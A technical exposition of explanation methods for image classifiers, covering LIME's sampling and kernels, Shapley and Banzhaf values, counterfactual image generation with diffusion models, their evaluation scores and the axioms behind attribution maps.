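LIME's regions follow the colours and edges of the photograph, whereas the grid cells of a Grad-CAM map come from the network's architecture. The method needs only scores from the classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* for classifiers of any kind, including text classifiers. More than 21,000 papers had cited the original by January 2025, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) in *Which LIME should I trust?*.

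### The algorithm

To explain the score $S_c(x)$ of a photograph $x$, LIME goes through six steps:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the photograph into $d$ superpixels. The default, quickshift, groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour.
2. LIME draws $n$ random patterns $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, in which 1 keeps a region and 0 switches it off.
3. For each pattern it makes a copy of the photograph and fills the "off" regions with grey or another replacement value.
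4. The classifier scores every copy.
5. Each copy receives a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
6. LIME fits a linear model $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j$ to the scores and displays the regions with the largest positive $w_j$.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(z^{(k)})\,\big(S_c(x^{(k)}) - g(z^{(k)})\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z^{(k)}) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, x^{(k)})^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

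where $x^{(k)}$ is the copy made from pattern $z^{(k)}$ and $D$ is a distance. The function $\pi$ is the weighting kernel, and its width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls as copies become less like the original. The term $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any model with more than $K$ non-zero weights, so that users would see only a few regions. Finding the best $K$ regions exactly would take too long. They therefore chose them with Lasso, a regression that pushes many weights to zero, and then fitted those $K$ weights by least squares.

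The standard software works a little differently. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that, by default, it makes 1,000 copies of the image, gives each region an even chance of being kept, and fills each removed region with its own mean colour. It also uses ridge regression instead of Lasso. Ridge regression shrinks the weights but keeps all the regions, and users typically look at the top five.

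In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues explained why a network had labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard, and they concluded that the explanation increases trust in the network because the mistake looks reasonable. This argument relies on plausibility. They tested faithfulness on text classifiers, without any images. Those classifiers used at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered over 90% of these words.

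They also described two limits of LIME. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of regions can explain the label, because the tint is everywhere. If the score is far from linear even near the photograph, there may be no faithful linear model. For the second problem, they suggested reporting how well the linear model fits the copies' scores. The usual measure is the local $R^2$, the share of the variation in those scores that the linear model reproduces.

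### A classifier with three regions

A small example shows what a good fit can hide. Suppose a photograph has three regions and the classifier computes

$$S(z) = 0.1 + 0.6\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2 z_3$$

Region 1 adds 0.6 by itself. Regions 2 and 3 add a total of 0.2, but only when both are visible, as a hull and a sail might if the classifier responds only to the pair. There are only eight patterns, so LIME can score them all and the result doesn't depend on random sampling. With equal weights and no penalty, the least-squares fit is $g(z) = 0.05 + 0.6 z_1 + 0.1 z_2 + 0.1 z_3$.

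| Visible regions | Classifier score | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.9 | 0.85 |

The fit is off by 0.05 on every score, so the mean squared error is 0.0025. The variance of the scores is 0.0975, which gives $R^2 = 1 - 0.0025/0.0975 \approx 0.97$. Yet removing region 2 from the full photograph lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, a drop of twice the region's weight. Region 2 adds 0.2 to the score when region 3 is visible and nothing when region 3 is hidden, and the fit averages the two cases. The $R^2$ is high despite this error because region 1 accounts for 0.09 of the 0.0975 variance.

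A weight of 0.1 correctly describes the average effect of region 2 over all the patterns, but most users would probably misread it as region 2's contribution to the score of this photograph.

### What the weights converge to

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's weights settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. If the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally, these values are

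$$w_j = \mathbb{E}[S_c \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[S_c \mid z_j = 0]$$

or the average score with region $j$ visible minus the average with it hidden. RISE uses only the first of these averages, so its values for irrelevant regions are far from zero. In the earlier example of the pier with water on both sides, LIME gives each side 1/2 and irrelevant regions 0, so it finds the duplicated evidence that occlusion misses.

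LIME has more trouble when a classifier's score depends on several regions jointly. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the shape extends over $p$ superpixels, LIME gives each of them a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$, and runs on a handwritten digit matched this prediction. They consider the even division sensible, since no other regions matter. But with eight superpixels, each weight is only about 1/128, even though hiding any one of them drops the score from 1 to 0. In a real photograph, weights that small could easily be lost in the random errors of the fit.

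A narrower kernel reduces this dilution. According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023), a very wide kernel gives the averages above, known as Banzhaf values, and a very narrow one gives the effect of removing each region from the intact photograph. For the three-region classifier, the very narrow kernel gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The default kernel falls in between and gives regions 2 and 3 about 0.15 each. However, no single width handles both joint and duplicated evidence well. On the pier, a very narrow kernel would give both sides of the water 0, as occlusion does.

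Another choice of kernel produces Shapley values, which come from game theory. A region's Shapley value is its effect on the score when it joins the regions already visible, averaged over every order in which the regions could appear. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's regression yields these values if it has no penalty and uses the kernel

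$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of visible regions. They called this version Kernel SHAP. The kernel is infinite for the full photograph and for the one with every region hidden, which forces the fit to match both scores exactly. The weights then add up to the difference between them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) confirms that other kernels don't guarantee this. If a classifier needs three regions together to output 1, their Shapley values are 1/3 each, while the equally weighted fit gives 1/4 each. With the three-region classifier above, Shapley values are again 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, so they also halve the evidence that two regions supply jointly.

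For a classifier that is linear in the pixels, Garreau and Mardaoui found that a region's weight is

$$w_j = \sum_{u \in \text{region } j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

where $\lambda_u$ is the classifier's coefficient for pixel $u$ and $\bar{x}_u$ is the fill. This is the sum of the region's Integrated Gradients values with the filled image as the baseline. For deep networks the link is looser. They compared the top five regions from the two methods by the Jaccard index, the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on either. It was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on small images, but between 0.35 and 0.43 for three large networks on ordinary photographs. Chance would give about 0.05.

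### Choosing the regions

The segmentation determines which parts of an image LIME can single out. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used scanned invoices, budgets and forms to compare quickshift and SLIC, another standard superpixel algorithm, with regions based on page layout (boxes around blocks of text, a regular grid, or a mixture). To measure consistency, they repeated LIME on the same page with new random patterns and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

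Insertion and deletion tests measure whether the top-ranked regions affect the classifier's score. Insertion starts from a black image and restores regions from highest weight to lowest, while deletion blacks them out in the same order. Each test's result is the area under the curve of the classifier's score, so a good ranking should have a high insertion result and a low deletion result.

| Regions | Consistency | Local $R^2$ | Insertion | Deletion |
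|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that segmentation is the main influence on consistency. However, they varied only the segmentation and the number of copies, keeping the same kernel, black fill and classifier, so their comparison can't show whether those matter more. Part of the effect of segmentation comes from the number of regions. A grid of 16 cells has only 16 weights to estimate, and consistency fell as the number of regions rose.

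The best segmentation depends on the measure. Segmenting the page into text boxes, with the rest as one region, gave the highest $R^2$ but the worst deletion result and nearly the worst insertion result. Quickshift had a higher $R^2$ than SLIC but was much less consistent.

Segmentation can also hide a shortcut. Many of these documents carry identification codes that happen to predict the class. Telnoff and colleagues cite evidence from earlier work, independent of any explanation map, that covering the codes sharply reduced classifiers' accuracy. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME ranked the code first on 15 when the regions were text boxes. With SLIC regions, the code was in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues think SLIC merges the small code with the blank paper around it. The comparison somewhat favours text boxes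 because it counts only the pages where LIME ranked the code first with text boxes.

### Filling the gaps

Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear classifiers also shows a weakness of the default fill. If a region is a single flat colour, filling it with its mean colour changes nothing, so $x_u - \bar{x}_u$ is 0 and the region gets no weight, however much the classifier relies on it. LIME would therefore give a plain white hull no weight. Black fill avoids this for other colours, but black regions then get no weight, as happens in Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

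Masking with flat patches also produces strange images. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) found that a few classes, especially "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze", dominated a network's predictions for 100,000 of LIME's masked copies. LIME would then be fitting its linear model to the network's behaviour on images unlike those it was trained on. The paper introduced LIME-G, which uses an inpainting network to fill the gaps with plausible content that matches the surroundings. LIME-G's maps changed less than LIME's when the number of superpixels rose from 50 to 150.

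Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, compared three versions of LIME on photographs:

- Standard LIME fills each hidden region with its mean colour.
- LIME-G uses an older inpainting network called DeepFill.
- Their own method, LILI, uses a newer one called LaMa and can extend the hidden area by a few pixels. Without this margin, LaMa sometimes redrew the missing object from traces left along its outline.

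Lindl and colleagues ran every method ten times on each of 100 photographs, using the same superpixels, and measured how well the runs agreed on the ranking of the top ten regions. Average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.889 for standard LIME, 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME-G. They suggest that the methods rank in this order because a flat fill is the same every time, while the content that an inpainting network paints into one region depends on which other regions are hidden. Some of standard LIME's stability may therefore come from the artificial fill.

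Explanation quality was estimated indirectly by cropping each photograph to the smallest rectangle containing the high-weight regions, enlarging the crop and having the classifier score it. The measure rewards small crops that keep a high probability, and lower values are better. Standard LIME, the most stable method, had the worst average, at −1.625. LILI's best version reached −1.816, and LIME-G's results ranged from −1.637 to −1.744. These differences are small, since scores for the middle half of the photographs spanned more than a full point for every method. Because the measure favours compact evidence, a correct map that highlighted water all around a boat would score badly.

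LILI's copies were much more like real photographs, as measured by the statistics of the network's internal activations. By the same measure, LIME-G's were less realistic than flat colour, at least with the version of DeepFill that Lindl and colleagues used. Inpainting therefore doesn't always produce realistic copies, and even when it does, the map may not be faithful.

### Stability, local R² and faithfulness

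Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found LIME far less stable than Lindl and colleagues did. Even with more than 2,000 copies, the top 20 regions from two runs had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, or around 11 regions in common. The local $R^2$ was close to zero. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the kernel. In their formula, a copy's weight depends on how many regions are hidden. With 20 regions and a width of 0.25, hiding half of them gives a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and hiding just one gives about $10^{-7}$. The penalty then outweighs the data and pushes all the regions' weights towards zero, so chance determines their order.

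Garreau and Mardaoui give the same default width but a different distance, based on the angle between the pattern and a row of ones. With that distance, a copy with half its regions hidden has a weight of about 0.5, and the penalty hardly matters. This could explain much of the gap between the two stability results, although the experiments also used different networks and measures of agreement. A published result for "default LIME" is hard to interpret without knowing which kernel was used.

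Tan and colleagues proposed drawing patterns close to the original more often, so that the copies no longer need weights. Their version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each region with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, and they report stable maps from 200 to 400 copies. But at a width of $\sigma = 0.25$, a region is hidden in only about one in nine million draws under this formula. If the experiments used the formula exactly, nearly every copy was the untouched photograph. Ridge regression on identical copies gives every region the same weight each time, so the maps would be identical and contain no information about the classifier.

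Stability measures only how much the random patterns affect the map. Using more copies reduces that effect but not the bias from the segmentation, the fill and the linear model. The fit for the three-region classifier has no random error, yet it gives region 2 a weight equal to half the drop in score that removing it would cause. Instability is more informative, because if two runs rank the regions differently, at least one ranking must differ from the one LIME would converge to with more copies.

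A high $R^2$ means that the linear model predicts the classifier's scores well on average over the copies. A few strong regions can be enough to produce a high $R^2$, even if the weights of the other regions are misleading. The linear model can also rank the regions correctly when $R^2$ is low. For the classifier that needs three regions together, the equally weighted fit has an $R^2$ of only 3/7, or 0.43, but it still gives positive weights to exactly the right regions, although the sizes of those weights are unreliable.

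Both measures also depend only on the altered copies. Lin and colleagues point out that two classifiers can agree on every real image and still get different explanations from methods like LIME, because they may respond differently to images with parts replaced. A LIME map can therefore accurately describe how a classifier reacts to patches of flat colour without reliably showing what it uses in ordinary photographs.

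## How counterfactual images and difference maps are made and scored

Where LIME needs many altered copies of a photograph, counterfactual methods look for a single one that changes the classifier's decision. Most start from a definition that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 for automated decisions in general. For a photograph $x$ and a target class $c'$, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, write it as

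$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \; d(\tilde{x}, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}) = c'$$

where $f(\tilde{x})$ is the class to which the classifier assigns an image and $d$ is a measure of distance between two images. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, give the version that algorithms usually work with, which turns the condition into a penalty:

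$$\lambda \, L(\tilde{x}, c') + d(\tilde{x}, x)$$

Here $L$ measures how far the classifier's output is from the target class. A larger $\lambda$ makes the class more likely to change but allows bigger edits. Some methods therefore try several values of $\lambda$ until the class changes.

### The distance measure decides which pixels change

Suppose a classifier gives a two-pixel image the score $S = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, where each pixel value lies between −1 and 1, and changes its decision when the score falls to zero. At $(1, 1)$ the score is 7, so a change $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ reaches the boundary if $3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2 = -7$. Infinitely many changes satisfy this equation, and the distance measure determines which one is chosen.

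| Distance to minimise | Change | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | (−0.84, −1.12) | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Total absolute change | (0, −1.75) | (1, −0.75) |
| Largest change to any pixel | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The smallest change in Euclidean distance is $-\tfrac{7}{25}(3, 4)$, which points directly opposite the gradient $(3, 4)$. The smallest total absolute change alters only the second pixel, because each unit of change there lowers the score by 4 instead of 3. The largest single change is smallest when both pixels move by the same amount.

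A difference map would therefore show both pixels with the second one brighter, the second pixel alone, or both equally bright. All three cases use the same classifier and photograph, and all three altered images lie exactly on the boundary, so a pixel's absence from a difference map is no evidence that the classifier ignores it.

### Why the nearest image is usually noise

On a deep network, this search rarely finds anything a person could recognise. Suppose the score is roughly linear near a colour photograph of 227 by 227 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and that its derivatives have an average size of 0.01. Changing each of the photograph's 154,587 values by 0.01, with every change pushing the score the same way, moves the score by $154{,}587 \times 0.01 \times 0.01$, or about 15. That could easily change the decision, but nobody would notice the difference in the picture.

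Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. The fast gradient sign method produces one in a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \eta \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, c')\big)$$

It moves every pixel by the same small amount $\eta$, as in the last row of the table. (Oueslati and colleagues print a plus sign, but with their definition of $L$ that step would lead away from the target class.)

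Adversarial noise meets Wachter's definition, and it isn't unfaithful either, since the classifier really does respond to it. It fails as an explanation because a person can't learn anything from it. Sevellec and colleagues therefore add a condition that Artelt and Hammer introduced in 2020:

$$q_{c'}(\tilde{x}) \geq \varepsilon$$

where $q_{c'}$ is the probability distribution of real images of class $c'$. The altered image must be a reasonably likely member of its new class.

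This condition depends on what real images look like, not on what the classifier has learned, which is a problem when the classifier relies on a shortcut. For the classifier that recognises boats by the water, the most informative counterfactual would be the same boat on dry land, now labelled "aeroplane". But hardly any real picture of an aeroplane looks like that, so a strict version of the condition would rule it out, and the search would have to produce an image of an actual aeroplane instead. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) notes that methods which use generative models to make counterfactuals plausible often produce explanations that don't match how the classifier makes its decisions.

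### Removing and swapping regions

One way to avoid noise is to allow only large, visible changes. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, divide the photograph into superpixels, as LIME does, and look for a small set $E$ whose removal changes the class:

$$f(x \setminus E) \neq c, \qquad f(x \setminus E') = c \;\text{ for every smaller set } E' \subset E$$

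The second condition makes the set irreducible, meaning every superpixel in it is needed. In one example, removing a few parts of a "warplane" changes the classifier's answer to "wing". A variant called SEDC-T continues until the classifier gives a class the user has chosen.

The algorithm first removes each superpixel individually. If no removal changes the class, it takes the superpixel whose removal lowered the score most and tries removing it together with each of the others, and so on. In the earlier example of the pier, removing the water on one side has no effect, so the first round doesn't show that the water matters. The search may add an irrelevant piece of sky before it finds both sides of the water. Vermeire and Martens therefore suggest a final check of all subsets of the answer, which would drop the sky. The result is then irreducible, but a smaller set may exist elsewhere in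 the picture. As with LIME, the result also depends on the replacement value.

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) replaces removed pixels with content that a generative model produces from the rest of the image. The method learns a removal probability for each pixel and displays these probabilities as an explanation map. The paper compares finding the smallest region whose replacement lowers the class score with finding the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is replaced.

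The first goal is closer to a counterfactual, but it produced more artefacts. Chang and colleagues suspect this is because a network with 1,000 classes offers many ways to raise the probability of any of the other 999, which also makes adversarial examples easy to find. They used the second goal for the rest of their experiments. The resulting maps identify evidence that is enough to keep the class, but removing that evidence would not necessarily change the class.

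*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) takes the new content from a real photograph of the target class. The method passes this photograph and the original through the convolutional layers, then copies cells from the target photograph's feature grid into the original's until the decision changes. For example, to explain why a network labels a bird "crested auklet" and not "red-faced cormorant", the method marks the beak in both photographs.

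To choose each swap, the search tries every pairing of a cell in one grid with a cell in the other, which is 65,536 pairings for two 16-by-16 grids. A faster version that uses gradients found the same answer in about 80% of cases on bird photographs.

Goyal and colleagues call their explanations faithful by design because they come directly from the network's features. This is true of the swapped features, but users see two photographs with marked regions. Each cell in the feature grid depends on a wide area of the photograph, as with HiResCAM, so pasting the marked beak into the first photograph might not change the decision. The classifier's final layers received a mixed set of features that no actual image has.

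### Generating a new image

Other methods use a generative model to redraw the whole picture. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. C3LT (2022) compresses the photograph into a short code, moves the code towards the target class, and has a GAN draw the result. In training, moving the code to the other class and back must return the original. Sevellec and colleagues point out that C3LT needs a separate set of models for each pair of classes, or 499,500 sets for 1,000 classes. StylEx searches a GAN's code for individual visual attributes that affect the classifier's decision. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) swaps regions instead, on the grounds that realistic synthesis is difficult.

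Diffusion models have since made realistic pictures much easier to produce. They learn to remove noise from images in many small steps. To edit a photograph $x$, a counterfactual method first adds noise $\epsilon$ to it,

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

where a smaller $\bar{\alpha}_t$ means more noise. This erases detail but keeps the general layout. The model then removes the noise while the classifier's gradient steers each step towards the target class. The difficulty is that most classifiers have only ever seen clean images, so their gradients on noisy ones are unreliable.

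DiME deals with this by completing the denoising at every step to get a clean picture for the classifier. If it starts 60 steps from the end, one counterfactual takes $60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}830$ denoising steps, close to the figure of around 1,800 given by Oueslati and colleagues. FastDiME estimates the clean picture in a single step. ACE first computes an adversarial example, then uses the diffusion model to turn the adversarial noise into a realistic change. DVCE adds a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial noise, and uses its gradient to the extent that it roughly agrees with the gradient of the classifier being explained, so the second classifier may influence what the picture shows.

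Several methods from 2026 try to keep the edit small and local:

- MaskDiME, by Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, lets only the pixels with the largest classifier gradients change, and chooses them again at every step. For smiles on faces, this is initially the top 5%.
- Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, keep the noise at one level, refine the picture up to 15 times, and stop once the target class has a probability of 0.85.
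- Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, edit a compressed version of the photograph. Where the classifier's gradient opposes the direction in which the generator is moving, they weaken only the opposing part.

All three methods use a saliency map to decide where the picture may change. MaskDiME uses plain gradients, FiRe uses SmoothGrad and CLEAR uses Grad-CAM. MaskDiME's edits coincide with a SmoothGrad map, which Guo and colleagues present as a strength, but a method that uses gradients to place its edits will tend to match a gradient map. Any error in the saliency map carries over to the counterfactual. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that noisy gradients can put the mask in the wrong place when there are many classes.

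CounterFlow works without a mask. It learns to turn images of one class directly into images of another, using pairs of similar images that the classifier puts in different classes. The classifier helps to train this model but doesn't guide individual edits. Oueslati and colleagues build the classifier into the generator, with an intermediate layer of named concepts that users can switch on and off. This method explains the built-in classifier, so it is of little use for explaining an existing network.

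### From two images to a difference map

Displaying the difference map, $x' - x$, requires the same choices about signs and colour channels as displaying a saliency map. The map also looks the same whether the classifier caused a change or the generator introduced it independently of the classifier.

Compression is one source of such changes. CLEAR's encoder and decoder unintentionally alter the background slightly, so the final step copies the original pixels back everywhere outside the editable region. The mean squared error outside the region was 0.011 without this step and is zero by construction with it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the zero error doesn't show that the method chose the right region.

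How the method handles noise also affects which parts of the image change. In the FiRe experiments, a version that removed noise step by step to add a smile also changed the hair and the background. A version that kept the noise at one level concentrated the changes around the mouth. Both versions explained the same classifier, so at least some of the extra changes came from the editing procedure.

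A difference map also shows how much each pixel changed, but not how much that change contributed to the decision. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) addresses this by using the counterfactual as the baseline image for attribution methods such as Integrated Gradients. For the two-pixel classifier, each pixel's value is then its change multiplied by its weight. When both pixels fall by 1, the difference map shows them as equal, but their contributions to the fall in score are 3 and 4. A pixel that the generator altered but that has no effect on the classifier's score would get 0. The resulting map is more informative than a difference map, but it has the weaknesses of whichever attribution method it uses.

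### The usual scores

The flip rate is the share of counterfactuals that the classifier puts in the target class. Other scores measure closeness to the original, sparsity and realism. On faces, closeness is often measured as the similarity between the two images according to a face-recognition network, with a maximum of 1. Sparsity is the average number of facial attributes that change. Realism is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's internal activations on the counterfactuals with those on real photographs. A lower FID is better.

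Zeng and colleagues report these results for adding or removing smiles on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits:

| Method | Flip rate | Face similarity | Attributes changed | FID | Split FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 0.67 | 2.63 | 18.1 | 27.7 |
| ACE (version with absolute distance) | 95.0% | 0.89 | 1.56 | 3.21 | 20.2 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 0.94 | 1.41 | 2.51 | 18.1 |
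| FiRe | 99.9% | 0.93 | 1.22 | 1.98 | 17.9 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 0.94 | 1.30 | 2.18 | 17.4 |

The newer methods do better on every measure, but the FID column exaggerates the difference. A counterfactual that leaves most of the photograph unchanged gets a low FID however odd the edited part looks, because most of its pixels match a real picture. Split FID avoids this by comparing counterfactuals made from one half of the photographs with the photographs in the other half. DiME's FID is about seven times as high as MaskDiME's, but its split FID is only about 1.5 times as high. The gap may shrink partly because split FID uses smaller samples, which tend to raise all the values.

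High flip rates on faces also do not reliably carry over to other images. DiME's flip rate was 0% on three pairs of animals, such as sorrel horses and zebras, from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. FastDiME reached 99% on smaller portraits but only 14 to 20% on the animals. MaskDiME and CLEAR stayed above 99% on both. On a ten-class set of small photographs, Sevellec and colleagues report a flip rate of 100% for CounterFlow and 16% for FastDiME.

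Improving one score can worsen another. FiRe's early stopping improved the FID from 3.47 to 1.98 and reduced the number of changed attributes from 1.42 to 1.22, but the classifier's output also moved less towards the target (0.62, down from 0.66). Another common score improves when a counterfactual's attributes change together as they do in the training data. If smiling people in the photographs often wear make-up, adding make-up along with the smile may improve that score, whether or not the classifier responds to make-up.

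None of these scores measures faithfulness. A method could score well on all of them by adding a convincing smile that has no effect on the classifier and changing the decision with adversarial noise hidden in the same image.

### Which part of the edit changed the decision

Running the classifier on a counterfactual image shows whether the class changed, which is a more direct check than any available for a saliency map. But this tests only the edit as a whole. If the edit replaces water with grass and a boat with an aeroplane, the change of class doesn't show which replacement mattered.

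CounterFlow provides a clear example of unnecessary changes. Sevellec and colleagues recorded the classifier's prediction at each stage between the original and the counterfactual, and in most examples the prediction changed early. They conclude that most of the path makes the change plausible rather than causing it, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the edits as minimal. Anything the generator drew after the class changed was not needed to change it, but still appears in the difference map between the original and the counterfactual.

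Stopping early removes some of this surplus. Another remedy is to undo parts of the edit and run the classifier again. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* looks for the smallest region where replacing the photograph's content with the counterfactual's changes the class. If transferring only the grass into the boat picture is enough to make the classifier output "aeroplane", the wings and fuselage in the counterfactual were unnecessary, and the test shows that the classifier uses grass as a shortcut.

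The attribution method only proposes the region, and the classifier's output on the mixed picture confirms or rejects it, so the result doesn't depend entirely on another explanation map. This approach has two limits. If either the grass or the aeroplane would be enough on its own, the smallest region contains only one of them. The mixed picture may also be out of distribution, with half a wing attached to a hull, and the classifier may respond to the join.

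In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) object more broadly that counterfactual algorithms lack a basis in causal theory and tend to show spurious correlations. For image classifiers, this objection applies to claims about individual parts of an edit and to any conclusion about boats or diseases themselves. It is still safe to say that the whole edit caused the new answer, because changing the input and observing the output is an experiment on the classifier.

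### Trying the image on another classifier

Undoing visible parts of the edit won't help if invisible noise changed the decision. Adversarial noise often depends on one network's particular weights, so researchers test whether the counterfactual also changes another network's answer. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) train a second network from scratch to imitate the first and count the counterfactuals that both networks put in the target class.

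They ran this check on classifiers with planted shortcuts. In one dataset, the task was to judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background indicated the correct answer in 98% of the training images. In the other, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut was the person's gender. Their comparison includes their own method, DiDAE, which edits the image representation of a large pretrained network, and SCE, which Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) built to meet several requirements at once in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*.

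They also measured how much the counterfactuals helped repair the classifier. For example, if a counterfactual changed the classifier's prediction without changing the hair, they added it to the training data with its original label and retrained the classifier. The gain is the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that retraining closed. Accuracy is averaged over groups such as blond men and women who aren't blond.

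| Method | Square: both networks change | Square: gain | Hair: both networks change | Hair: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 6.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 18.3% |
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 19.9% |
| FastDiME | 6.5% | 8.8% | 12.0% | −5.6% |
| SCE | 36.0% | 88.8% | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| DiDAE (best version) | 17.5% | 82.6% | 42.0% | 20.4% |

DiME, ACE and FastDiME had flip rates of 95% or more on smiles, but at most about a quarter of their counterfactuals passed here. The results are only loosely comparable because the tasks and classifiers differ. The pass rate is also a share of all counterfactuals, including those that failed to change the first network's prediction, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the edits were adversarial.

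*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of failure by counting only counterfactuals that changed the first network's answer. If 50 of 100 counterfactuals change the first network's answer and 20 of those also change the second's, Bender and Morik's rate is 20% and this paper's transfer rate is 40%. A method can have a high transfer rate even if very few of its counterfactuals change the first network's answer, so a comparison needs both the flip rate and the transfer rate.

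Passing the check shows that a change matters to more than one set of weights, but it doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. On the hair task, SCE's counterfactuals passed more than three times as often as ACE's, yet the gains differed by only 3.5 percentage points. A counterfactual can also fail the check and still be faithful to the first classifier, which may rely on a visible feature that the second network didn't learn. The check would treat a change to that feature like noise.

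The same work proposes three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. It should be a realistic image, nearby realistic images should also belong to the new class, and the change should point along the gradient at the decision boundary. The last condition seems too strict. In the two-pixel example, the Euclidean solution meets it, but the solution that changes only the second pixel has a cosine of 0.8 with the gradient, where 1 is perfect alignment. That change is just as real and arguably easier to understand. The condition also doesn't exclude adversarial noise, which can point along the gradient too.

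### Other routes to the same class

Even a clean and necessary edit shows only one way to change the decision. A classifier might stop predicting "boat" if either the water or the hull were removed, or if the picture were much darker. A user who sees only the edit that removes the water could conclude that the hull doesn't matter.

Running a method again with different random noise shows some of the other edits that would change the classification. Guo and colleagues did this five times per photograph and used a network trained to judge visual similarity to measure how much the results differed. The average difference was 0.214 for DiME, 0.040 for MaskDiME and 0.017 for ACE. They argue that irrelevant changes to the background inflate DiME's figure, which is plausible because its edits spread widely. But a mask that confines every run's edits to the same region will also produce similar images,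 so MaskDiME's low figure doesn't show that no other edits would have changed the classification.

SCE searches for alternative counterfactuals by blocking the regions it has already changed. Bender and Morik report that it has difficulty finding more than two per photograph and can't separate causes that occupy the same pixels. DiDAE instead produces one counterfactual for each direction in the pretrained network's representation, such as hair colour or apparent gender. To target a particular classifier, it approximates that classifier with a linear model and calculates an edit that reverses the linear model's decision. Each edited image must therefore still be checked on the original classifier.

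## What mathematical analysis shows about the maps

Some properties of saliency maps and LIME maps follow from the method's formula alone, so researchers can prove them without any experiment.

### Axioms and what they leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues found that every experiment they could think of confused the errors of a classifier with those of the explanation method. They therefore began with axioms, which are properties that they thought any explanation map should have. If $a_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$ and $x'$ is the baseline image, the main axioms are:

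- Completeness: the values add up to the change in score, $\sum_i a_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same score to every possible image get the same map, however they are built.
- Sensitivity: if the photograph and the baseline differ in one pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets a non-zero value.
- Dummy: a pixel that never affects the score gets zero.
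- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps.
- Symmetry: two pixels with interchangeable roles get equal values if they are equal in the photograph and equal in the baseline.

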